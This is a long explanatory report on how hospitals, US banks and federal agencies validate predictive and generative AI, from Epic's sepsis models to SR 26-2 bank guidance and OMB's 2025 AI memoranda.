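Epic disputed the findings, as Stanford's *Flying in the Dark* notes, but the Michigan hospital's result was not an exception. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined the independent tests of the original sepsis model and got an AUC of 0.65. Epic's readmission model scored 0.70, much closer to the company's figure of 0.73. Reported results can therefore be nearly right for one product and badly wrong for another, and a buyer cannot tell which from the vendor's sales material.

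Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the second as a set of decision trees that learns from each hospital's own records and uses a newer international definition of sepsis.

The new version performs better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays at four large health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But alerts were still frequent, and most were false alarms. Performance also varied considerably between institutions, even though the model is trained on local data. The study recommends that hospitals validate the model themselves and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

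The result also depends on whether the tester grades the model once per patient or once per prediction, since the model recalculates a patient's risk throughout the stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) did both for version 2. Per hospital stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. Per prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-prediction figures describe what a nurse who receives the alerts would experience. A hospital that calculated only the per-stay figures could in good faith report a successful test, and its staff could still start ignoring the alerts.

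### How much testing has increased

Nong and colleagues published the first national figures on whether hospitals test predictive models locally in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The figures come from 2,425 hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

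The federal brief by Chang and colleagues, which used the 2024 survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems. Of those hospitals, 82% tested the models for accuracy, 74% tested them for bias and 79% checked them after launch. Compared with the *Health Affairs* figures, these results suggest that accuracy testing rose by 21 percentage points in a year and bias testing by 30.

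Most of that apparent rise comes from a change in what the researchers counted. The survey asks what share of a hospital's models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with answers from "all" to "none". The *Health Affairs* percentages match the hospitals that tested all or most of their models, whereas the brief's headline figures include hospitals that tested only a few. The brief also gives both measures for both years:

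| Hospitals using predictive models that tested them for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, most or all models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, most or all models | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch, at least a few models | not asked | 79% |
| Performance after launch, most or all models | not asked | 58% |

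(The 63% differs slightly from the 61% in *Health Affairs*, probably because the two teams treated missing answers differently.)

The share of hospitals that do any testing therefore barely changed. Hospitals that already tested some models extended the practice to more of them, by 8 points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Those increases are statistically significant but may partly reflect who answered, because the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. The researchers weighted the answers for hospital size, ownership and location, but could not correct for hospitals being more likely to answer if they were proud of their AI programs.

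*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports somewhat lower figures from the same 2024 survey: 65.6% tested most or all models for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. It counts 1,752 hospitals as model users, compared with the brief's 1,587, because it includes hospitals whose models run outside the record system. It also reports that almost a third of hospitals followed none of the three practices (accuracy tests, bias tests and monitoring). But it counts a practice only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its models, so that third includes hospitals that tested some of their models.

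### What a "yes" proves

In 2024, 15% of hospitals that used predictive models didn't know whether the models had been tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had been tested for bias. If the brief included the "don't know" answers in its total, as its notes suggest, only about 3% said they had tested none of their models for accuracy. Hospitals that don't know whether their models were tested are probably not acting on any test results.

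A "yes" is also weak evidence. The question doesn't specify who did the evaluation, so a hospital could count a test the vendor ran on the hospital's data. The words "or health system" let a small hospital count a test done at its system's flagship hospital, on different patients. Either of the two ways of grading Epic's sepsis model would also qualify for a "yes". And the survey doesn't record how many patients the test covered, when it took place, what it found or whether the hospital changed anything in response.

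The person who answers the survey may not know how the hospital evaluates its models. The survey goes to the chief executive, who passes it to whoever knows most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. But hospitals hold IT staff accountable for evaluating models less often than any other group. The answers are better evidence of whether a hospital has a testing process than of whether that process would catch a bad model.

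### Which hospitals test

The gaps between hospitals are much larger than the change from one year to the next. The brief's 2024 figures for testing in this table appear to cover most or all models:

| Type of hospital | Used predictive models | Of users, tested accuracy | Of users, tested bias | Of users, monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
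| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Customer of the leading records vendor (Epic) | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

All of the improvement in accuracy testing seems to have come from hospitals in systems, where the share testing accuracy rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, the share went from 44% to 41%. Some of the rise may come from a few decisions at headquarters, since one central team can test a model for twenty hospitals. Among for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, 85% reported testing for accuracy in 2023 and 83% in 2024, and the figures for bias were the same. These matching figures suggest that some chains may have answered once for all their hospitals.

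Multiplying the columns shows that about 21% of all system hospitals use predictive models without having tested most of them for accuracy, as do about 22% of independent hospitals. The shares are similar because independent hospitals test less, but most of them also use no models. Nong says in the Tradeoffs interview that a hospital that cannot validate a tool has two bad options. It can use the tool anyway and risk harming patients, or avoid it and lose any benefit it would have brought.

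Lack of skill explains part of the pattern. In the 2023 data, hospitals that had built some of their own models were more likely to test locally, which Nong and colleagues attribute to building and testing requiring similar expertise. About a quarter of the hospitals that used models relied entirely on their records vendor, so they may never have needed an analyst who could build or test them. Money also matters, since hospitals with higher operating margins tested more, although rich hospitals also tend to employ more analysts.

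Whether hospitals test a model also depends on their motive for doing so. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test them than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. Clinical mistakes bring lawsuits and attention from regulators. But if a scheduling model double-books patients it expects to miss their appointments, a patient who gets only five minutes with the doctor will probably never learn why. According to Chang and colleagues, the share of hospitals using models that apply them to billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year. Hospitals may have analysts who could test these models but not ask them to.

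### Generative AI in the health record

Hospitals have adopted generative AI much faster than they have developed the ability to test it. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI within their record systems in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% used it in 2025, including tools outside the record system. Counting only tools within the record system, 61% used it, which is nearly double the 2024 share and more than hospitals had planned.

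The records vendor strongly influenced which hospitals adopted generative AI first. In 2024, 48.8% of Epic's customers already used it in their records, compared with 15.6% of Oracle's. Hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy were more likely to be using generative AI than other hospitals that used such models (46.5% against 27.5%). But among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with all three testing practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started than those with only one. Everson and colleagues suggest that the most thorough testers wait for better evidence. The comparison cannot prove that, but it is consistent with hospitals that have good testers finding more reasons to delay.

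These 2024 figures don't show whether hospitals tested their generative tools, because the survey covered only tests of predictive models. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) added a separate question about generative tools. The question gives "usefulness of generated text" as its example of accuracy, a much looser standard than sensitivity. The most common generative tool, which 73% of hospitals used in 2025, is the ambient scribe, software that listens to a doctor's visit and drafts the note. A doctor might find a draft very useful even though it contains a dose that nobody mentioned.

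To test an AI scribe, a hospital has to compare its notes with recordings of the visits and count what the software left out or invented, with separate counts for patients who have strong accents or use interpreters. It cannot wait for an outcome to check the notes against, as it can with a sepsis prediction. Checking notes is closer to the application testing that the insurer needs than to validating a risk score, and an analyst who is good at one may have little experience of the other.

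### Shared testing and help from the vendor

Small hospitals have too few cases to tell whether a prediction tool is good enough, however much skill or money they have. Critical access hospitals, a federal category for small, remote hospitals, have at most about 25 beds. Suppose one has 20 cases of sepsis in a year and its model catches ten. The observed sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%, and there are too few cases to compare men with women, let alone smaller groups.

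Shared testing addresses both shortages. Twenty similar hospitals could pool 400 cases, agree on one definition of sepsis and pay one team to do the analysis. The confidence interval around a sensitivity of 50% would narrow to about 45% to 55%. The model could still fail at one hospital without the pooled result showing it, so each hospital would need to track its own alerts and missed cases after launch. Because Epic's second sepsis model performed so differently at four large health systems, a small hospital should also be wary of relying on a result from a university hospital.

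Nong favors the regional extension centers as a model, which helped poorly funded hospitals and clinics install electronic records. She argues in the Tradeoffs interview that the expertise to test AI exists, and that the problem is making it available outside a few rich health systems. Richwine and colleagues point to two existing options that could help: the Health AI Partnership, which runs a network of practice sites, and the federal Rural Health Transformation Program, which could pay for training and staff. They offer no evidence yet that either has increased testing. An extension center would also have to compete for technical staff, and that competition makes evaluators expensive everywhere, but it would need to hire only one team instead of the twenty its members would otherwise need.

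The records vendor could help more cheaply. It already has the model and the connection to the hospital's data, and it could supply software that automatically calculates sensitivity, calibration and subgroup results. Epic's customers already test more than other vendors' customers, which may reflect such support, though they also tend to be larger and better funded. A federal rule from the Biden administration requires vendors to tell customers more about how they designed and tested their models. Before the rule, Stanford researchers compared the documentation of Epic's models with 15 sets of expert guidelines and found that it covered most of the dozen most common recommendations, but barely 40% of all 220.

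One objection is that the vendor would be helping to check its own product. Without falsifying anything, it could make the model look better by choosing the definition of sepsis, grading the model per patient instead of per prediction, or leaving out the comparison with nurses. The vendor's software also would not cover products from other companies, including most of the chatbots that hospitals offer to patients.

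For an independent hospital that now tests nothing, a vendor's testing tool would still be an improvement, provided someone else sets the rules. An extension center could set the definitions, the groups to compare and the acceptable number of false alerts before anyone sees the results, and the hospital could then run the vendor's software with those settings. The center would also need to recalculate a sample of results from the raw records to check that the software counts correctly. The hospital would still have to decide for itself how many false alerts its nurses can handle, and switch the model off if there are more.

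## American banks and their model validation teams

A large American bank relies on statistical models to estimate whether a borrower will repay a loan, how much the bank could lose in a bad week on the markets, and which payments look like fraud. It builds some of these models and buys others. It also employs model validators, whose whole job is to test the models that their colleagues want to use, whereas hospitals usually spread the checking of their prediction tools across committees, department heads and IT staff.

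Supervisors, the government agencies that inspect banks, are a large part of the reason banks have model validation teams. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. Binding rules on how much capital the largest banks must hold also require validation. Banks also had their own motive, because bad lending models lose them money. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 comment piece from the trade publication Risk.net, says that supervisors let industry practice mature and then codified it.

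### What supervisors expected from 2011

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), written jointly with the OCC and usually called SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Each bank was to keep an inventory of the models it used, was developing or had recently retired. Validators need this inventory because they cannot test a model they don't know about.

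The guidance's main principle was *effective challenge*, meaning that objective, informed people look for a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. This depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A validator lacks the incentive to find fault if their bonus rises with the number of loans, the competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and the influence if the head of lending can ignore them. Training can supply only the competence. The guidance relied on independence for the other two, so validators generally had no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passed.

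Validation had three parts. The first was a review of *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether the design made sense and whether evidence supported the choice of data and method. The second, *ongoing monitoring*, checked whether the model still worked as intended when customers, products or markets changed. The third, *outcomes analysis*, compared the model's estimates with what happened, often by *backtesting* it on a period its builders had not used.

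Suppose a credit model predicts that 3% of 2,000 borrowers, or 60, will default within a year, but 90 do. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the count by about √(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 7.6. The gap of 30 is almost four times that, so chance is a poor explanation. But defaults rise together in a recession, so the validator would next have to ask whether the economy had changed or the model had been wrong from the start.

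The 2011 guidance also told banks to review every model at least once a year. A bank that lacked the data for a proper test was to tell senior managers about the model's limits and consider restricting its use.

### Models whose workings the vendor keeps secret

A bank had to validate the models it bought as well as the ones it built. According to RiskSpan, a consultancy, the validator of a vendor's model often cannot interview the developer, read the code, see the development data or find out how custom settings change the results. Vendors' documentation also tends to consist of user guides, which explain how to run a model but not why its designers built it as they did.

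A validator can run some tests on a model without knowing how it was built. One is to score past applicants and compare the scores with their repayment records, much as a hospital tests a sepsis model on its own patients. Changing one input at a time, such as income, shows whether the score responds sensibly. The bank can also build a simple model of its own and examine the cases where the two models' scores differ. Conceptual soundness is harder to check, because a validator who has not seen the development data cannot tell whether it included many borrowers like the bank's.

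Under their 2011 guidance, since revised, supervisors expected banks to obtain evidence of how vendors developed their models, validate the models independently and plan for the loss of the vendor, according to a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A national bank with a large contract could probably get more evidence from a vendor than a small bank could.

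### The replacement of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with much shorter and looser guidance. The Federal Reserve issued it as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce quantitative estimates | Only complex ones, leaving out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and most fixed-rule software |
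| Which banks | No size threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; mainly banks with at least $1 billion in assets at the FDIC, which adopted it in 2017 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation and contingency plans | Validation, an understanding of the model and continued checks of its results; no explicit contingency plans |
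| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the expectation that validation generally comes before a model's first use. But the agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on how the bank organizes its risk department. Banks can also spend less effort on models they consider immaterial, based on each model's purpose and how much business depends on it. A mortgage default model would still need full validation, while a model that forecasts branch traffic might need only occasional monitoring.

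The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely for skipping a review, but could if an untested model put the bank in danger. The 2011 guidance was not formally binding either, though banks had reason to treat it as if it were. According to the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, Congress's auditors concluded that the 2011 guidance was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

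When it announced the change, the OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and base examinations on risk. The burden argument has some force, because a validator who spends a week on the yearly review of a low-risk spreadsheet has less time to test the model that sets credit limits. Lighter guidance could improve testing if banks move validators to higher-risk models, or weaken it if they cut the teams.

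### From credit scores to language models

Most banks had already left generative AI out of validation. The Risk.net comment piece describes how they classified Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on OpenAI's language models, as a productivity tool and then gave it to employees. The wording of SR 11-7 partly supported this, since the 2011 guidance defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a summary of an email is not one. But the guidance also called for a "rigorous control process" for tools outside that definition.

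An April 2026 canvass of 13 banks, summarized on Risk.net's *Risk Management* page, found that only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JPMorgan, decided according to the level of risk. Citi and JPMorgan have large risk departments, so a lack of validators probably doesn't explain their choice. According to the comment piece, banks made validation optional because they feared falling behind in adopting AI and because many doubted that validation was possible. One bank's head of AI told Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model such as the one behind Copilot.

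That is a good objection to repeating the developer's model evaluation, but a weaker one to testing applications. A bank can check whether Copilot leaves missed payments out of its summaries of loan files, even though it can't check everything Copilot might write. Krishan Kumar Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citi, wants banks to go further, classifying both the generative system and each application built on it as models and formally validating them before use. Sharma accepts that this validation can't be as exhaustive as it is for older models, and calls human review the most important control against invented facts. The recommendation draws on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders have to take it as an experienced practitioner's judgment.

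Validators would keep many of their skills, such as choosing a sample, documenting a test, monitoring results and resisting colleagues who want a quick approval, but their methods need more work. *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*, also from Risk.net, describes the old assumption that a model produces stable, repeatable output from the same inputs. That assumption doesn't hold for language models. Backtesting doesn't work either, because a loan summary, like an AI scribe's note, has no later outcome to check it against. Somebody who understands lending has to compare the summary with the loan file.

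Informa Connect, a conference and training company, advises validators to run the system repeatedly on a fixed, versioned set of cases and report the range of results, including the worst failures. A faithfulness score of 0.9 alone, to use its example, doesn't show how uncertain the result is. If that score meant that 45 of 50 summaries were faithful to the file, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 96%. Like Kalkar and colleagues, Informa Connect recommends a new check after each update or change of use, and a yearly review would miss most of these changes.

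AI agents that move money or open accounts are even less like a credit score. The American Banker piece points out that when several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so errors spread. If five agents in a loan process each make the right decision 98% of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole process is right only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), even if every agent passed its own test. Validators know part of this problem, because under SR 26-2, banks should also look at interactions among ordinary models. They have had less reason to learn how an attacker could trick an agent into misusing its access, so they would need help from security staff.

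The other difficulty is the number of applications. Risk.net describes banks facing hundreds if not thousands of new ones that use language models. Banks and supervisors do not appear to publish the size of validation teams or their backlogs, so the strain is hard to measure. But if 500 applications each took one validator six weeks, a bank would need about 65 validators for a year. Even a bank that wants to validate every application therefore has to sort them by risk. The danger is that the department that wants to use an application will also be the one that decides it is low-risk.

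### What supervisors still expect for the excluded systems

Banks must still manage generative AI despite the exclusion, and SR 26-2 leaves them to choose the controls under their general risk management. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the three regulators would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. By early December, there was no public sign that they had done so.

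*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the Federal Reserve and OCC now raise AI in every routine examination. Examiners ask what limits a bank has set on its systems, how people review the output, who can step in when a system fails, and whether the bank can switch it off. They also ask whether vendors and their subcontractors meet comparable standards. In June, the agencies were mostly gathering facts and had not required particular practices.

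In November, the OCC (2026) published *Super Intelligence*, a framework for its examiners. (The title follows an executive order that renamed artificial intelligence; it doesn't refer to machines smarter than people.) Examiners are to look harder at systems whose failure would do more harm, whatever the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. The scope of the guidance in SR 26-2, by contrast, depends on the technology. It would exclude a language model that estimated the chance that a payment breaks sanctions, but cover an older statistical model that did the same job.

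Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, says that monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. It also says that the extent and independence of validation may depend on how much a system's answers vary and how often its developer updates it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks' lawyers will presumably still read it closely, since it shows what an examiner might ask.

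The American Banker critic thinks regulators were right to remove a framework that did not fit language models, but wrong to put nothing in its place. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the critic argues, banks trusted models that badly underestimated losses, and nobody with enough independence challenged them. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI, but the bank has no agreed standard for a good answer. The OCC has since addressed part of this criticism with a framework that tells examiners what to consider but sets no minimum that every bank must meet. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is less worried and argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

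Some politicians want stronger supervision. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. Restoring that power would probably affect testing more than another list of principles would, because SR 11-7 influenced banks only as long as they expected examiners to act on it.

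### Community banks

Most American banks are far below the $30 billion threshold. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. The agencies reason that these banks use fewer and simpler models, and that their ordinary controls usually suffice. SR 26-2 can still apply to a small bank with unusually many or complex models.

For now, many community banks use AI for modest tasks. Independent Banker, a trade magazine, describes them using Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT to summarize emails and draft documents. These uses don't justify a team of full-time validators. But a small bank can also buy a complex lending model, and wrongly refusing a loan harms the borrower as much as it would at a large bank.

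A small bank, like a small hospital, has too few cases to test a vendor's model well, even with a skilled validator. If it makes 150 loans a year and three borrowers default, the observed default rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 5.7%. A model that underestimated the risk by half could easily pass. The bank could collect several years of loan data, but by then the vendor may have changed the model.

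Supervisors could put some of the questions to vendors instead. Many small banks rely on a *core service provider*, a company that runs their accounts and payments software, and federal law lets the banking agencies examine these companies. In September 2026, the agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers and issued a statement on community banks' dealings with core providers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, also have new AI questions and risk tiers for their examiners. A provider that serves hundreds of banks could pool their loan records for a backtest, as small hospitals could pool their sepsis cases. Examiners would then need to check the test only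 once, and each bank would only have to show that its borrowers and its use of the model were similar enough for the result to apply.

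## US federal agencies buying AI

US federal agencies use AI to assess benefit claims, match travelers' faces at airports and draft documents. They buy much of it from companies, so they need people who can judge a proposal before signing and check the system afterwards. Agencies answer to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which sets the rules for their use of AI, and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits them for Congress. They have no outside supervisor like the ones banks have.

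GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviews 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security (DHS) and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's shared purchasing. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. They chose the purchases for variety and state that findings from the sample cannot be generalized, so the review can show how a problem arises but not how common it is.

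GAO found six problem areas, including prices, data rights and slow contracting. The two most relevant to testing are getting access to technical experts and doing early testing with continuous evaluation. Officials at all four agencies and at the Commerce Department reported both problems. GAO's method made this agreement more likely, because it started with problems that most of the five had raised and then checked them with all five.

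### Where expertise was missing

VA officials told GAO that they struggled to write effective *evaluation factors* for buying Automated Decision Support, a system that helps assess veterans' benefit claims, because they had too little technical expertise. Evaluation factors are the criteria that an agency announces in advance and uses to compare bids. Someone who had tested such systems might have asked each bidder to process 500 old claims with known outcomes, then counted the errors for each type of claim. An agency without such a person can end up grading how well the bidders describe their software. GAO does not name anyone who supplied the missing expertise. The officials concluded that technical experts need to help choose the vendor.

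The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, ran into the skills shortage after awarding a contract for a system that flags unusual activity on computer networks. CISA relies on experts to oversee the vendor's work, but officials had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, and some of the purchasing work ran late.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had a different problem when it bought generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so officials used an existing one that limited the terms they could add. As a result, they could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. More data scientists would not have solved this, because the officials already knew they wanted testing. DHS has since retired the tool.

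Maven, a Defense Department program that searches images for potential military targets, is the best example of a buyer that learned from experience. It began without well-defined requirements because the department wanted results quickly, and officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They later brought computer scientists, software engineers and test specialists into purchasing decisions. They tried out several vendors' systems under small contracts before committing to larger ones, and are adding performance requirements to the next contracts. GAO does not report whether the models became more accurate. Maven could apply its early lessons because it kept buying, whereas an agency that buys one system may not get to apply what it learned for years.

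An agency can also bring in outside experts. For its chatbot, the Air Force worked with the Wright Brothers Institute, a nonprofit, and paid for expert help in assessing what the technology could do. But officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex.

### What the White House budget office requires

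The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers agencies' use of AI. It sets special rules for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used for medical diagnosis, decisions on federal benefits or identifying criminal suspects is high-impact when an agency relies on it to that degree.

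An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, and the tests must reflect the results expected in the real world. It must also write an impact assessment, monitor the system, train the people who operate it and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to appeal, and users and the public must be able to give feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. A small agency therefore needs at least two people who understand the system, one to write the assessment and another to review it.

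OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, directs agencies buying AI to assemble teams with expertise in technology, law, privacy and other relevant fields. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use test data it has defined itself. The data should resemble the inputs the system will receive in use, and the vendor should not have access to them, since a vendor that trains its model on the test questions can get a high score with a poor product.

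The two memoranda are not fully consistent on vendor testing. When an agency cannot inspect a model, M-25-21 allows it to send test data to the vendor and get the results back, which shows the vendor the test questions. M-25-22 also lets the vendor do the testing in some cases, but the agency must oversee it closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, if practicable. Checking a vendor's test takes much of the same skill as running one, so this option reduces an agency's workload more than its need for expertise.

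M-25-22 says agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable" test proposed systems before choosing one. GAO's summary lists this testing as only encouraged. The difference may matter little in practice, because an agency without experts can argue that testing was not practicable.

The purchasing rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to renewals after that date. All the contracts in GAO's sample are older, so they show the problems OMB was trying to solve but not whether its rules work.

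### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the required practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, from a news site that covers government technology, describes the answers and public inventories of the 28 agencies that it contacted. These are some of the results:

| Agency | Status in April 2026 |
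|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed its monitoring plans and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Met some requirements for two high-impact uses, with no information on appeals for either |
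| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not meet all requirements |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including versions of Microsoft's Copilot |
| DHS, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update and did not reply |

VA's 90 completed entries are the largest sign of compliance, but like a hospital's "yes" in a survey, they reveal little about the quality of the tests. An agency's assurance that it complies is not strong evidence either, since NASA's inventory contradicted the agency's statement.

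Few agencies are missing, but their absence matters. One of them is DHS, whose agents use a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's operations for more than 50 days, which may explain part of the delay. But agencies had a year's notice, and the Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024.

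Reclassification is the easiest way to avoid testing. It can be correct, because a Copilot that drafts emails is not the basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the agency that would pay for the tests also classifies the system, much as a bank department may rate the risk of its own application.

Whether an AI hiring tool counts as high-impact depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for the decision. OPM's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, guidance from the government's personnel office, covers hiring tools that OMB presumes to be high-impact. It lets agencies apply the required practices, request a waiver or document why the tool does not meet the definition. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM thinks tools that support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category. An agency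 could check this for its own tool by counting how often recruiters depart from the AI's ranking. If they do so only twice in a ranking of 200 applicants, the software is probably the principal basis for the decision, even though a person makes it.

### Waivers and other exemptions

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following the practice would increase risk overall or seriously hinder critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and generally publish a summary. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer approves them and they meet certain conditions. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

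Waivers were rare in April. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, though the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. Agencies can avoid all the requirements by reclassifying a system, so they may seldom need a waiver. The small number of waivers is therefore weak evidence that agencies are testing their systems.

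DHS has since made its AI rules easier to waive. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A critic at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that these waivers need no independent review and never expire. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's yearly renewal should still apply to waivers of the high-impact practices. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

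### Gains and losses of technical staff

Some of the agencies GAO reviewed have lost many employees since 2025. *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA has lost about a third of its staff. That figure covers every kind of job, so it does not show how many data scientists left. House Democrats want GAO to find out what capabilities the agency lost. GAO found that FEMA also cut staff without considering the effect on future disasters and has no strategic workforce plan (Newhouse, 2026, *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response*). Without such a plan, FEMA may not know whether it still has enough people to check a vendor's model.

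The cuts have also reached statistical agencies. Heckman (2026), in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin*, names the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics among those hit hard, and cites experts who expect that replacing the lost expertise will take time. Statisticians at these agencies know how to draw samples and measure error, so they would have been well suited to help other agencies design tests.

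Fewer staff can also mean less human oversight. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring and with minimal access to other systems. Those controls reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't show whether its work is correct. This was one official's view at a conference where a Customs and Border Protection adviser favored keeping humans involved. Using Rojas's approach for high-impact AI would conflict with OMB's requirement for human oversight.

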